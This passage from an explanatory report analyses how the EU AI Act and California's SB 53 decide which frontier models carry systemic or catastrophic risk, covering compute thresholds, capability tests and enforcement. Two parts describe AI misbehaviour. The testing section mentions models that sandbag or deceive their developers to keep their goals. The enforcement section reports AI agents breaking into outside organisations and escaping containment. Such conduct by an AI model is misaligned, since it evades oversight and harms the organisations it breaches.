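Defenders of the definitions can point out that the law uses open standards in many areas. Drivers must take reasonable care, though no statute lists every way to be careless. California's case against OpenAI rests on a law that, as Xinhua explains, bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices". Businesses manage to operate under it even though "unfair" has no precise measure.

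This shows that a law can work without exact terms, but courts have worked out what "reasonable care" means over many thousands of accidents. Catastrophes are rare, so judges will have few chances to clarify what counts as a material risk of an AI-assisted plague. EU financial law also defines systemic risk in open-ended terms, such as "serious negative consequences", but Palumbo argues that financial regulators work with clearer mandates and sets of indicators.

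Regulators could supply the missing detail instead, and the EU has begun to do so. Developers who sign its Code of Practice must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They must also define measurable levels for most risks based on what a model can do, including at least one that their model has not reached, and allow a safety margin. But each company sets its own levels, and its risk estimates can be as loose as "moderate" or "critical".

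Nobody in California has a similar job. The state's Department of Technology will review some of the act's definitions every year, including "frontier model" but not "catastrophic risk", and it can only make recommendations to the legislature. Large developers set their own thresholds for deciding whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Courts would probably interpret "catastrophic risk" only if the attorney general sued a developer or an employee sued over retaliation.

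Defenders can also argue that developers could game exact numbers. If California set the limit at a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per year, a developer could adjust its assumptions until its estimate came out at 0.9 percent. Nobody can measure such a chance that precisely, so developers could benefit from optimistic assumptions while appearing rigorous. Under a looser standard, a judge could ask whether the developer's reasoning was honest. This argument is stronger against a numerical probability than against California's casualty figures, because the number of people in hospital would be much harder to fake.

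### Where the objection succeeds

Vague definitions create little uncertainty about who gets the California label, because SB 53 covers developers based on the compute they use, not on the definition of catastrophic risk. In the EU, too, most developers can start from the compute presumption. The objection that the definitions are vague is stronger when a developer contests that presumption, or when the Commission wants to label a model below the threshold for having equivalent capabilities or impact. The outcome then depends on which models count as the most advanced, and officials have a lot of freedom to decide that.

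Vague wording can also make a developer's duties too weak. A company that chooses its own measure of catastrophic risk has little reason to worry about how vague the word "material" is, and SB 53 doesn't punish a false statement about such risks if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. Employees are in a worse position because they must judge for themselves what "catastrophic risk" covers, with their jobs at stake. The act protects them for reporting a danger if they have reasonable cause to believe that it is specific and substantial and results from a catastrophic risk, even if they turn out to be wrong. They can also get protection for reporting a breach of the act, but this helps only if they know of one.

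Legislators could fix some of these problems in a few sentences by defining "incident" and "serious injury" and stating whether lost income counts as property. The missing probability would be harder to fix, because experts have no reliable way to estimate it.

For the EU, Hacker and colleagues suggest separating the definition of systemic risk from the rule about which models to regulate. Lawmakers could then limit the duties to the largest models for practical reasons, such as sparing small companies, without implying that other models are harmless. That would remove most of the confusion over "specific", but it would not provide a way to measure systemic risk. The criteria they propose for recognising a systemic risk don't provide one either. These are the scale of the damage, harm to groups beyond the sum of individual injuries, irreversibility, and the complexity that lets failures spread.

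## What triggers the label: computing power, tested ability or company size

A definition of catastrophic harm rarely determines which models get a label. Officials can't measure a disaster that hasn't happened, so lawmakers choose something they can measure and set a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible measures into four groups: the size of the developer, the resources used to build the model (including training compute), the model's test results, and its impact once people use it. Danger rises gradually from one model to the next, so any threshold puts some nearly identical models in different classes. Every measure is also imperfect, so a threshold can miss a dangerous model or label a harmless one, and moving it to reduce one error usually makes the other more common.

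### How to calculate training compute

Most labels use training compute, which engineers estimate with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, because the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

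Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B (2024), which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 but well below California's 10^26. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published the same year, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the formula includes only those. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, its total is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds and less than a tenth of Llama's. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives the same totals, citing the developers' reports.

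A developer can do this calculation before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. But companies don't always disclose the exact compute they used, or even track it, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). The research group Epoch AI therefore estimates many models' compute from their scores on standard tests. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. Regulators also mostly have to trust the figures developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical system for checking them.

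### How many models cross the thresholds

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It gives compute figures for 25 of them, and only two exceed 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Another 22 models probably fall below 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI couldn't confidently rule them out.

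Both classes are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast 103 to 306 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. The largest models are already far above both thresholds. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures of nearly 10^27 calculations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, almost a hundred times the EU threshold.

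As a result, a fixed threshold soon stops picking out exceptional models. Epoch AI's list still includes GPT-4 and Inflection-2, both from 2023. It also includes two models from the French company Mistral, at about 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25, which would no longer qualify for the EU label if the threshold rose to 10^26. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Revising the threshold also has support beyond companies seeking lighter rules, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

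The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year, but Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update. In the United States, the investor David Sacks objected in October 2026 to a draft federal bill that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

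Nobody has derived the right computing threshold from evidence about danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research shows models above 10^26 FLOP to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of California's vetoed SB 1047 chose that figure to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Proposals for international agreements differ widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which include a numerical threshold. The strictest would regulate training from 10^22 FLOP and prohibit it above 10^24, which would rule out both Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. Two others would prohibit training only above 10^27.

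### Why compute drifts away from danger

Even a well-chosen threshold becomes less accurate as developers find ways to get more ability from the same compute. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for some dangerous ability by two-thirds each year. If the ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, it will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. A model trained in three years could then have the ability and still fall below both the EU and California thresholds. AI could speed up this decline if developers use it to find more efficient designs.

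Distillation has a similar effect. A developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one, and the small model keeps much of the large one's performance. Training the small model may take little compute, although it depends on the large model, whose training took much more.

Other gains come after training. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, works through a problem before answering and usually does better when it has more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in programming and mathematics, though SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. Neither the EU threshold nor the one in Biden's order counts the compute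 a model uses to answer questions. Including it would be awkward because the amount varies with each user and question.

Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can also add a lot of ability with little compute. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, the extra training that introduces reasoning is extremely efficient in data and compute. California counts fine-tuning towards its threshold, but a small addition does little to bring a model closer to it. Ten percent more compute would raise DeepSeek-V3's total only from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^24 operations.

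Developers and regulators can also disagree about what to count. Suppose a company spends 3 × 10^24 FLOP generating artificial training data with one model and 9 × 10^24 training another model on it. The second model is below the EU threshold if only its own training counts, and above it if the data counts too. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other hard cases:

- A training run fails halfway, and the developer restarts it from an earlier point.
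- A model continues to learn while people are using it.
- A model above the threshold discovers a better design for AI, and the developer uses the design to train a model below it.

A law can answer each of these questions, but the answers would need frequent revision. Different states could give different answers, so a model might count as a frontier model in one state but not another. Companies with a model near the threshold would have a reason to choose the most favourable counting method.

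Compute is still informative, since Epoch AI finds that models trained with more of it tend to score higher on tests. Lawmakers also often use rough substitutes for what they care about. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed today's compute thresholds. Such thresholds are therefore less likely to miss the largest new models than smaller ones with unusual abilities.

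### Two kinds of model that compute can miss

DeepSeek's models show how a capable general-purpose model can escape a label based on computing power. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported that the company's latest models fell below the threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training. Yet tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models. These results show that a low compute total is no evidence of good safeguards. They don't prove that the models could cause a catastrophe, because weak safeguards matter only if a model has a dangerous ability.

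ESM3, a specialised model developed by EvolutionaryScale, designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This could help scientists develop vaccines, but it might also help someone design a biological weapon. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the EU should give ESM3 its systemic-risk label, which would require the developer to assess and reduce such dangers.

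They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small improvements can compound across the steps. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of completing each step, regardless of what happens in the others, the chance of completing all seven is about 0.8 percent. Raising the chance to 60 percent for four of the steps roughly doubles the overall chance, to about 1.6 percent.

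But nobody has measured how much ESM3 helps with any step. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that their model of an attack leaves out many practical obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding detection. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. Their case supports requiring an assessment of ESM3 more strongly than it supports the claim that ESM3 is dangerous.

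ESM3's training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission can designate models below that threshold, and the Act's criteria for doing so mention biological sequences. The larger obstacle is that only general-purpose models can receive the label. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it used more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, which seems to mean human language, while ESM3 generates only proteins.

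Qureshi and colleagues reply that ESM3 can do many distinct tasks within biology and that the guidelines aren't binding. They want the Commission to interpret "generality" more broadly, designate the model and revise the guidelines. Lawmakers could instead amend the Act to allow the label for models that aren't general-purpose. Either change would make the label less dependent on language, but officials would have to decide how many tasks a specialised model must perform, or how dangerous it must be, to qualify.

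The paper also appears to give the wrong compute figure for the smallest version of ESM3. It lists 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, but the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21. The developer would have had to run through the data about 165 times to reach the higher figure, which probably belongs to the largest version, with 98 billion parameters.

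The correction matters because only the smallest version is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it. EvolutionaryScale provides the larger ones through an online service with safety filters. If the corrected figures are right, the special threshold for biological models in Biden's order, 10^23 FLOP, would have covered the largest version but not the open-weight one. The open-weight version would also fall below the compute figure in the Commission's guidelines, so removing the language requirement alone might not be enough to cover it.

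### Testing what a model can do

Capability evaluations could catch small or specialised models that a compute threshold misses. Bommasani and colleagues compare these evaluations to the US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products. A laboratory tests the product itself, so the factory's size and costs don't matter. Similarly, a law could label a model that finds software flaws well enough to enable serious cyberattacks, however little compute it used. Outside experts could repeat the tests if they had access to the model. The US order of June 2026 uses this approach, with a classified test of cyber capabilities.

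AI tests have no agreed standard like the one laboratories use to measure lead. Bommasani and colleagues hoped that the companies' own safety frameworks and testing by government institutes would eventually produce one.

Testers can also fail to bring out everything a model can do, a problem that researchers call weak elicitation. They may phrase the task badly, give the model poor tools or stop too soon. A failed test is therefore less conclusive than a successful one, because the testers may simply not have found the right method. The problem is worse with models like o1, which could fail with a minute to think and succeed with an hour. People who download an open-weight model can keep trying for months, far longer than METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. A regulator could allow for this by lowering the pass mark, but more harmless models would then be labelled.

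A model that recognises it is being tested might refuse a dangerous request that it would otherwise carry out, or perform worse than it could. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite preliminary evidence that advanced models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed in training. Researchers disagree about whether models would behave this way outside experiments. If they did, a good test result would be weak evidence of safety. A compute threshold avoids this problem because a model's behaviour in a test can't change how much compute was used to train it.

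Test results also arrive late. A developer can estimate compute before training but can't fully test a model until training ends, when it is too late to impose a rule about choosing the training data. Developers can test unfinished versions, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that abilities are hardest to judge during training. Testing after training can still work for a rule about release, as long as the law requires the result before the developer publishes the model.

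Finally, a label that depends on finding a danger gives developers a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public still relies on developers for much of what it knows about AI risks. A law could require testing of every model in a wider class, but developers might still make little effort to bring out dangerous abilities. Outside testers would reduce this problem if they had enough time and access.

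Measures of impact, such as user counts, become available even later. The EU's law on online platforms imposes extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and its AI Act lets the Commission consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Regulators can use these numbers to tell when much of the economy depends on one model. The numbers are less useful for assessing weapons risks, since a single user could cause the harm, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use it.

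### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Yale law professor Ramakrishnan propose labelling the developer instead of the model. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They offer the amount only as an example. Labelled developers' duties could range from publishing safety information to undergoing inspections like those at nuclear plants.

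Supporters of a threshold based on company spending argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so lawmakers would have to update the threshold less often. They also think legislators without technical training would find it easier to follow spending than changes in how developers train models. A high threshold would spare start-ups and let a small regulator concentrate on a few firms.

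Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect the design of a powerful new algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company has a highly capable AI agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge. Testing each model alone might reveal nothing alarming, but a rule for the whole company could require it to consider how the models might work together.

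A company-wide rule would also avoid the need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. If a law requires a safety report for every new model, someone must decide which of these changes create one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found, and report separately on major decisions likely to increase capability or the risk of severe harm.

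Companies could try to avoid the label by dividing their research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. They also expect such tricks to be obvious because so few firms can claim to be at the frontier. Their reply is fairly persuasive for American companies, whose accounts regulators can demand, but less so for a foreign developer that publishes an open-weight model and has no American office.

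A more serious objection is that small developers can build dangerous models. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general thresholds for company size, giving DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by some measures, such as number of employees. A threshold based on total size might also catch a huge retailer or carmaker that was only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI research spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would largely avoid this, but it could still miss a small, efficient developer.

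Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They think the largest developers would still need special rules, because their models would pose new or greater dangers. For everyone else, they admit they have no very good answer. Strict controls on who may own or use a powerful model could threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They prefer heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, which might be sensible but leaves small developers outside the label.

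The spending threshold would also need its own accounting rules. A company may use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, and the same engineers may work on both, so its lawyers would have to decide how much of the cost was research. These questions are more familiar than disputes about artificial data or restarted training runs, but the answers could still change a company's total from $990 million to $1.01 billion.

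### Combining triggers

Bommasani and colleagues tie the choice of threshold to the purpose of the law. A law meant to spare small firms can use company size, while one meant to prevent misuse should probably use tests of the relevant abilities. They also give three practical criteria for a threshold: when someone can know whether it has been met (determination time), how easily people can measure the quantity and agree on a method (measurability), and whether anyone outside the company can check the result (external verifiability). To illustrate the last, they cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and few concluded that it did.

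No trigger does well on all three:

| Trigger | When the developer can know | How easy it is to measure | Whether outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Good formulas exist, but people dispute what to count | Possibly, with help from data-centre operators |
| Capability tests | Mostly after training | Testers lack agreed methods and pass marks | Yes, with enough access to the model |
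| Number of users | After release | Hard for open-weight models | Sometimes, through market monitoring |
| Research spending | From budgets and annual accounts | Familiar methods, but unclear limits on what counts as AI research | Yes, if auditors can see the accounts |

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers shouldn't rely on training compute alone. If they use it at all, it may work best as a simple first filter, followed by a closer look at the models above the threshold. A developer would report its planned compute before training, and testers would examine the model later. A large but harmless model could then avoid the heavier duties.

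The filter still has to send dangerous models for testing. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would send Llama 3.1-405B but not DeepSeek-V3. Lowering it to 10^24 would include both, and probably the largest version of ESM3, but not the open-weight version. A lower threshold also means more models to test. In May 2025 Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23, about ten times as many as on its list of models above 10^25. A quick automated test might be practical for 324 models, but weeks of work by biologists and security experts on each would not.

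California applies most of SB 53's duties only to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Requiring both spares small firms, but it also means a model is exempt from most of the duties if either condition is unmet. A laboratory could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on a very powerful model and avoid those duties because it had not yet sold anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would cover that laboratory. They also consider a compromise close to California's approach, in which training one large model would bring the whole company under the law, including its activities unrelated to that model.

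The EU supplements its compute presumption with other evidence. When deciding whether to label a model below the threshold, the Commission can consider test results, the number of users and other measures. A panel of scientists can alert it to models that the threshold has missed. This system can catch more dangerous models than California's, but it makes it harder for developers below the threshold to predict whether their models will be labeled.

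Any combination of triggers will need revision. California's annual review, which starts in 2027, could lead to a higher compute threshold. But raising the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations would not cover a small model that becomes dangerous when it runs for an hour on a problem. To cover such a model, lawmakers would have to change what the law measures as well as the threshold.

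## How the European Union classifies models with systemic risk

A general-purpose model can get the EU's systemic-risk label in two ways. The label applies automatically if the developer trains the model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also label a model on other grounds. Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act set out both procedures and the duties that come with the label.

### From the threshold to a decision

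Suppose a company plans to train a model with 300 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training would take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times the threshold. Under Article 51, such a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which is enough for the label, so no official has to examine the model first.

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before a large training run begins, so the notice may be due before the model exists.

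Developers can estimate compute from the model's design, as the formula does, or from the chips they use and how long they run them. They must include the compute used to generate artificial training data, unless those data are publicly accessible. In the earlier case of a company that trains one model on artificial data from another, the EU therefore counts both amounts of compute if the data are private, which puts the model over the threshold.

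The company may argue in its notice that its model shouldn't have the label. The European Commission accepts two kinds of argument: that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The company has to prove its case, and Article 52 describes success as exceptional. Safeguards generally don't count in the company's favour.

The invented model's provider would have a good argument of the first kind. The model would use less than 3 percent of the compute that reportedly went into GPT-6 Astra, and its test scores would probably be far lower. Many more models will soon be above the threshold but well behind the frontier. If the Commission doesn't raise the threshold, it will have to grant "exceptional" exemptions routinely or keep the label on models that don't fit the definition of high-impact capabilities.

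The company's best evidence would be test results that don't exist yet when it sends its notice. The Commission may therefore consider information that arrives later, and its decision can set conditions for looking at the model again.

The duties begin when the model crosses the threshold and still apply while the Commission considers the company's arguments. If training takes 100 days at a steady pace, the invented model crosses the threshold on about the 37th day. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it notifies the company; otherwise they continue. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so even a company with a strong case could have to meet all the duties for months.

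The label covers every version that a developer makes from the same large pre-training run (the main stage of training), even one sold under a new name, because the Commission treats them all as the same model. This spares developers repeated notifications, but it can also delay compliance. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, and the Commission accepts that a version released now might still benefit from this later deadline. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it does, because the answer can depend on unpublished details of how the developer trained it.

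### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. It can also designate a model whose developer should have notified the Commission but didn't.

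The European Commission has appointed 60 independent experts, mostly academics, to the panel for renewable two-year terms. No country can have more than three nationals on it. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission still decides whether to label the model.

Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for that decision:

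- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- test results, including how autonomous the model is, how well it learns new tasks and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it;
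- the number of registered end users.

The annex assigns no weights to its criteria and sets a threshold for only one, the number of business users. Suppose a developer uses a large model to train a small one with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the small model is very good at working alone on long hacking tasks. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive, so it could label this model despite its small size. It could also decline to, and the developer would have little basis for predicting the decision.

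Until the Commission decides, the developer of the small model doesn't have to notify it or meet any of the extra duties. This route depends on an official or a panel member noticing the model. The Commission has tried to develop a more systematic method. Its Joint Research Centre gathered outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to work out when a model might pose systemic risk, and the European Commission (2025) published six reports from that work. The Commission can update the annex's criteria without passing a new law.

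A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. The developer must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. Progress by other developers might be one such reason, since a model that was among the most capable in February could be well behind by August. The Commission must take the request into account but doesn't have to reopen the case. If it reassesses the model and keeps the label, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

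This procedure requires new reasons, so it doesn't help a developer who only thinks the original decision was wrong. That developer would have to ask the EU's courts to annul the decision. The right to a reassessment covers only designated models. A developer whose model crossed the compute threshold, and who failed to persuade the Commission, has to rely on whatever conditions the Commission attached to its refusal.

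### What the label costs

Every developer of a general-purpose model in the EU must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for labelled models. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attacks that imitate a hostile user;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise during development;
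- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack.

The label also removes exemptions for open-source developers. Many of them don't otherwise have to write documentation for the authorities or for companies that use their models, but they must do so for a model with the label, however freely they share that model.

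Most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice. Developers who follow its Safety and Security chapter must write a general framework for managing systemic risk and send the AI Office a report on each labelled model, normally before release. The Code also sets deadlines for the first report of an incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

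The Code also covers how a company organises its staff. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks that the system functions. It must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. The Commission published this guidance more than a year after these duties began. The guidance focuses on the division of responsibilities because that part of the Code most needed clarifying.

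A developer can refuse to sign the Code and comply in another way, but it then has to show the Commission that its methods are adequate. In the first year, the AI Office promised to treat signatories who hadn't yet kept every commitment as acting in good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026. (The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not these.)

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The €15 million maximum applies to developers with turnover below €500 million, so it is proportionally heavier for them. A developer with €100 million in turnover could owe up to 15 percent of it, while one with €10 billion could owe up to 3 percent, or €300 million.

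Fines may matter less than the Commission's other powers. It can evaluate a model before release and restrict its sale in the EU, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also fine a developer for refusing a request for information, even if the developer has broken no other rule. The procedural rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, took effect on 10 August 2026. They cover how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission picks independent experts to examine it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must open proceedings and let the developer see the file and answer the preliminary findings in writing.

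### Companies that modify a labelled model

Many companies take a finished model and train it further on their own data. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the company must have used more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the invented model. A hospital group that adapted the model with 10^22 FLOP would be far below that threshold.

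A company whose modification exceeds the limit takes on a provider's duties, which may include those for systemic risk. Its technical documentation needs to cover only its changes and the new training data. The Commission thinks few modifications are this large today but expects more as companies use more compute to modify models.

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the company may be unable to calculate a third of it. In that case, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has the systemic-risk label and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. A company that used 10^24 FLOP to modify the model would be under the first limit but over the second, so it needs to know whether the original model has the label.

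The guide also works poorly when a company removes a model's safeguards, since this often takes very little compute. The Commission could still hold the company responsible under its broader test, which mentions systemic risk. But the Commission also maintains that safeguards don't affect whether a model presents systemic risk, which makes it harder to argue that removing them changes that risk.

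### The first months of enforcement

The day after its enforcement powers began, the European Commission announced a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

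The first requests for information went out three weeks later. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but didn't name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, says that companies with systemic-risk models got additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

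The requests followed incidents that summer in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. OpenAI did file a serious incident report. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, the consultant Hennis (2026) questioned whether the Act had required one.

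Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to Euronews. Virkkunen said in October that the first requests had asked about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they can't escape.

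The scientific panel met on 9 October to discuss the incidents and afterwards helped write questions for the two companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, confirms that the AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that the Commission asked about signs that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

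### Whether the rules cover testing

The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to these incidents. The models were being tested, and lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Act excludes models that exist solely for scientific research and development. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

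Virkkunen disagrees and considers the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Act and the Commission's interpretation of it partly support her view. Developers of labelled models must address risks that come from development as well as use, and the duty to notify can begin before training does. If one version of a model is already on the EU market, the Commission regards later versions from the same pre-training run as the same model, so an escape during a test of a later version could count as an escape by a marketed model.

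Her case is weaker for a new model that the company has never offered to anyone. The Commission could rely on its view that internal use counts as putting a model on the market if it affects the rights of people in the EU. An attack that exposed Europeans' personal data might qualify, so the question about effects on the EU would matter legally. But calling an accidental break-in a use of the model would be a stretch. The Commission's interpretation doesn't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means.

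If the lawyers are right, the label would not apply during much of the period when a company knows least about a new model's abilities. Lawmakers could cover this period by applying the security and incident duties to labelled models from the start of training, whatever the company plans to do with them. This would narrow the research exemption for a handful of very large training runs but barely affect university research.

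### Checking what developers report

The AI Office still depends heavily on what developers tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results, and they want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market.

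Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. That might be enough staff to question a few companies closely, but probably not to examine every model in a fast-growing class.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, thinks access alone won't solve the problem. Developers decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that these are decisions. She proposes a public classification that would reveal these choices without dictating them and make companies easier to compare. The AI Office would still have to decide which choices were unacceptable.

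Outsiders could see more by working inside the companies. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in frontier laboratories. The Commission is considering a related idea, embedded evaluation, and will hold an online workshop on it in January 2027. According to its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, independent evaluators would get the kind of access an employee has to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They could then examine the company's incident records and the models it uses only internally. METR had much less access in its short test of Claude Opus 5.5.

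Hardly anything about the plan is settled. The Commission is asking who should judge the evaluators' qualifications, whether evaluators should stay at a company continuously or visit periodically, and when the company could delay or redact their findings. It is also asking whether evaluators should have a cooling-off period before they can work for a company they evaluated, which could discourage them from going easy on a possible future employer. The workshop doesn't require companies to accept embedded evaluators. But Article 55 already requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so if the Commission concluded that the state of the art now included embedded evaluation, it might expect developers to use it without any change in the law.

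### The missing list

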